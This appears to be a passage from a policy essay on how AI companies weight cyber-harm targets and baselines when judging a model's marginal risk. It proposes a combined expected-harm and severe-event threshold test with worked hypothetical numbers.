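A company could also choose weights that make its model look safe. Suppose a model increases expected harm by 60 per cent for weakly defended targets and 5 per cent for hardened ones. The company has promised to add safeguards if the weighted increase exceeds 20 per cent. If it gives hardened targets 90 per cent of the weight, the increase is 10.5 per cent and it can release the model unchanged. If it gives them 10 per cent, the increase is 54.5 per cent and it has to add safeguards.

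Existing frameworks already leave a lot to the company's judgement. OpenAI must decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many". A commentary called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The choice of baseline also gives companies room to justify a release. Google DeepMind allows that a release may add little marginal risk because other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. That can be true, but releases made on that basis could also contribute to the gradual build-up of risk that worries Williams and colleagues. A company that chose both the baseline and the target weights could justify almost any release.

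In February 2026, Anthropic changed how its risk policy accounts for competitors. Under the earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low regardless of what other companies did. The newer policy separates the company's own plans from measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all of those measures alone. In return, it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

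Those approvals still come from within Anthropic. The policy requires outside review only in limited cases, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

A stronger arrangement would have outsiders set the target weights before a company tests its model. The company would then publish the weighted total and the result for each target class, with sensitive details removed. Anyone who disagreed with the weights could substitute their own and see whether the conclusion changed.

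### Using two tests

A weighted estimate and a threshold for severe events can work together if failing either one is enough to require action. In symbols, a company would add protections if

$$\Delta H > h \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta P(\text{loss} \geq X) > q$$

Here Δ*H* is the expected harm that the model adds across all target classes, and *h* is the most that is acceptable. The other condition sets a limit, *q*, on the added probability of a single event that costs at least *X*. Under both conditions together, a company couldn't use low expected harm to excuse a higher chance of disaster, or dismiss thousands of extra small victims because no single attack was a disaster.

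In a hypothetical case, *h* is $200 million a year, *X* is $10 billion and *q* is 0.5 percentage points. A model that helps criminals cause 10,000 extra losses of $50,000 each year adds $500 million in annual harm, so it fails the expected-harm test even if it can't break into any hardened system. Another model adds almost no ordinary crime but raises the annual chance of a $10 billion event by 1 percentage point. It adds an average of $100 million a year, so it passes the expected-harm test but fails the test for severe events.

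Companies can't measure such a small change in probability from records of past attacks, so they would need a substitute. A threshold like OpenAI's Critical level is a reasonable one, since a model that can exploit many hardened critical systems could plausibly cause an event of that size. But this threshold would miss some routes to disaster, including the one NotPetya took, so the test for severe events should also cover attacks that spread through shared software and known vulnerabilities.

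The value of *X* matters as much as the weights. If *X* were $1 billion, the test would cover another NotPetya. If it were hundreds of billions of dollars, as in the Preparedness Framework, the expected-harm test would have to account for the loss from such an attack instead. Most of that loss would fall on people who had no part in releasing the model, which is a good reason for governments rather than AI companies to set the limits.
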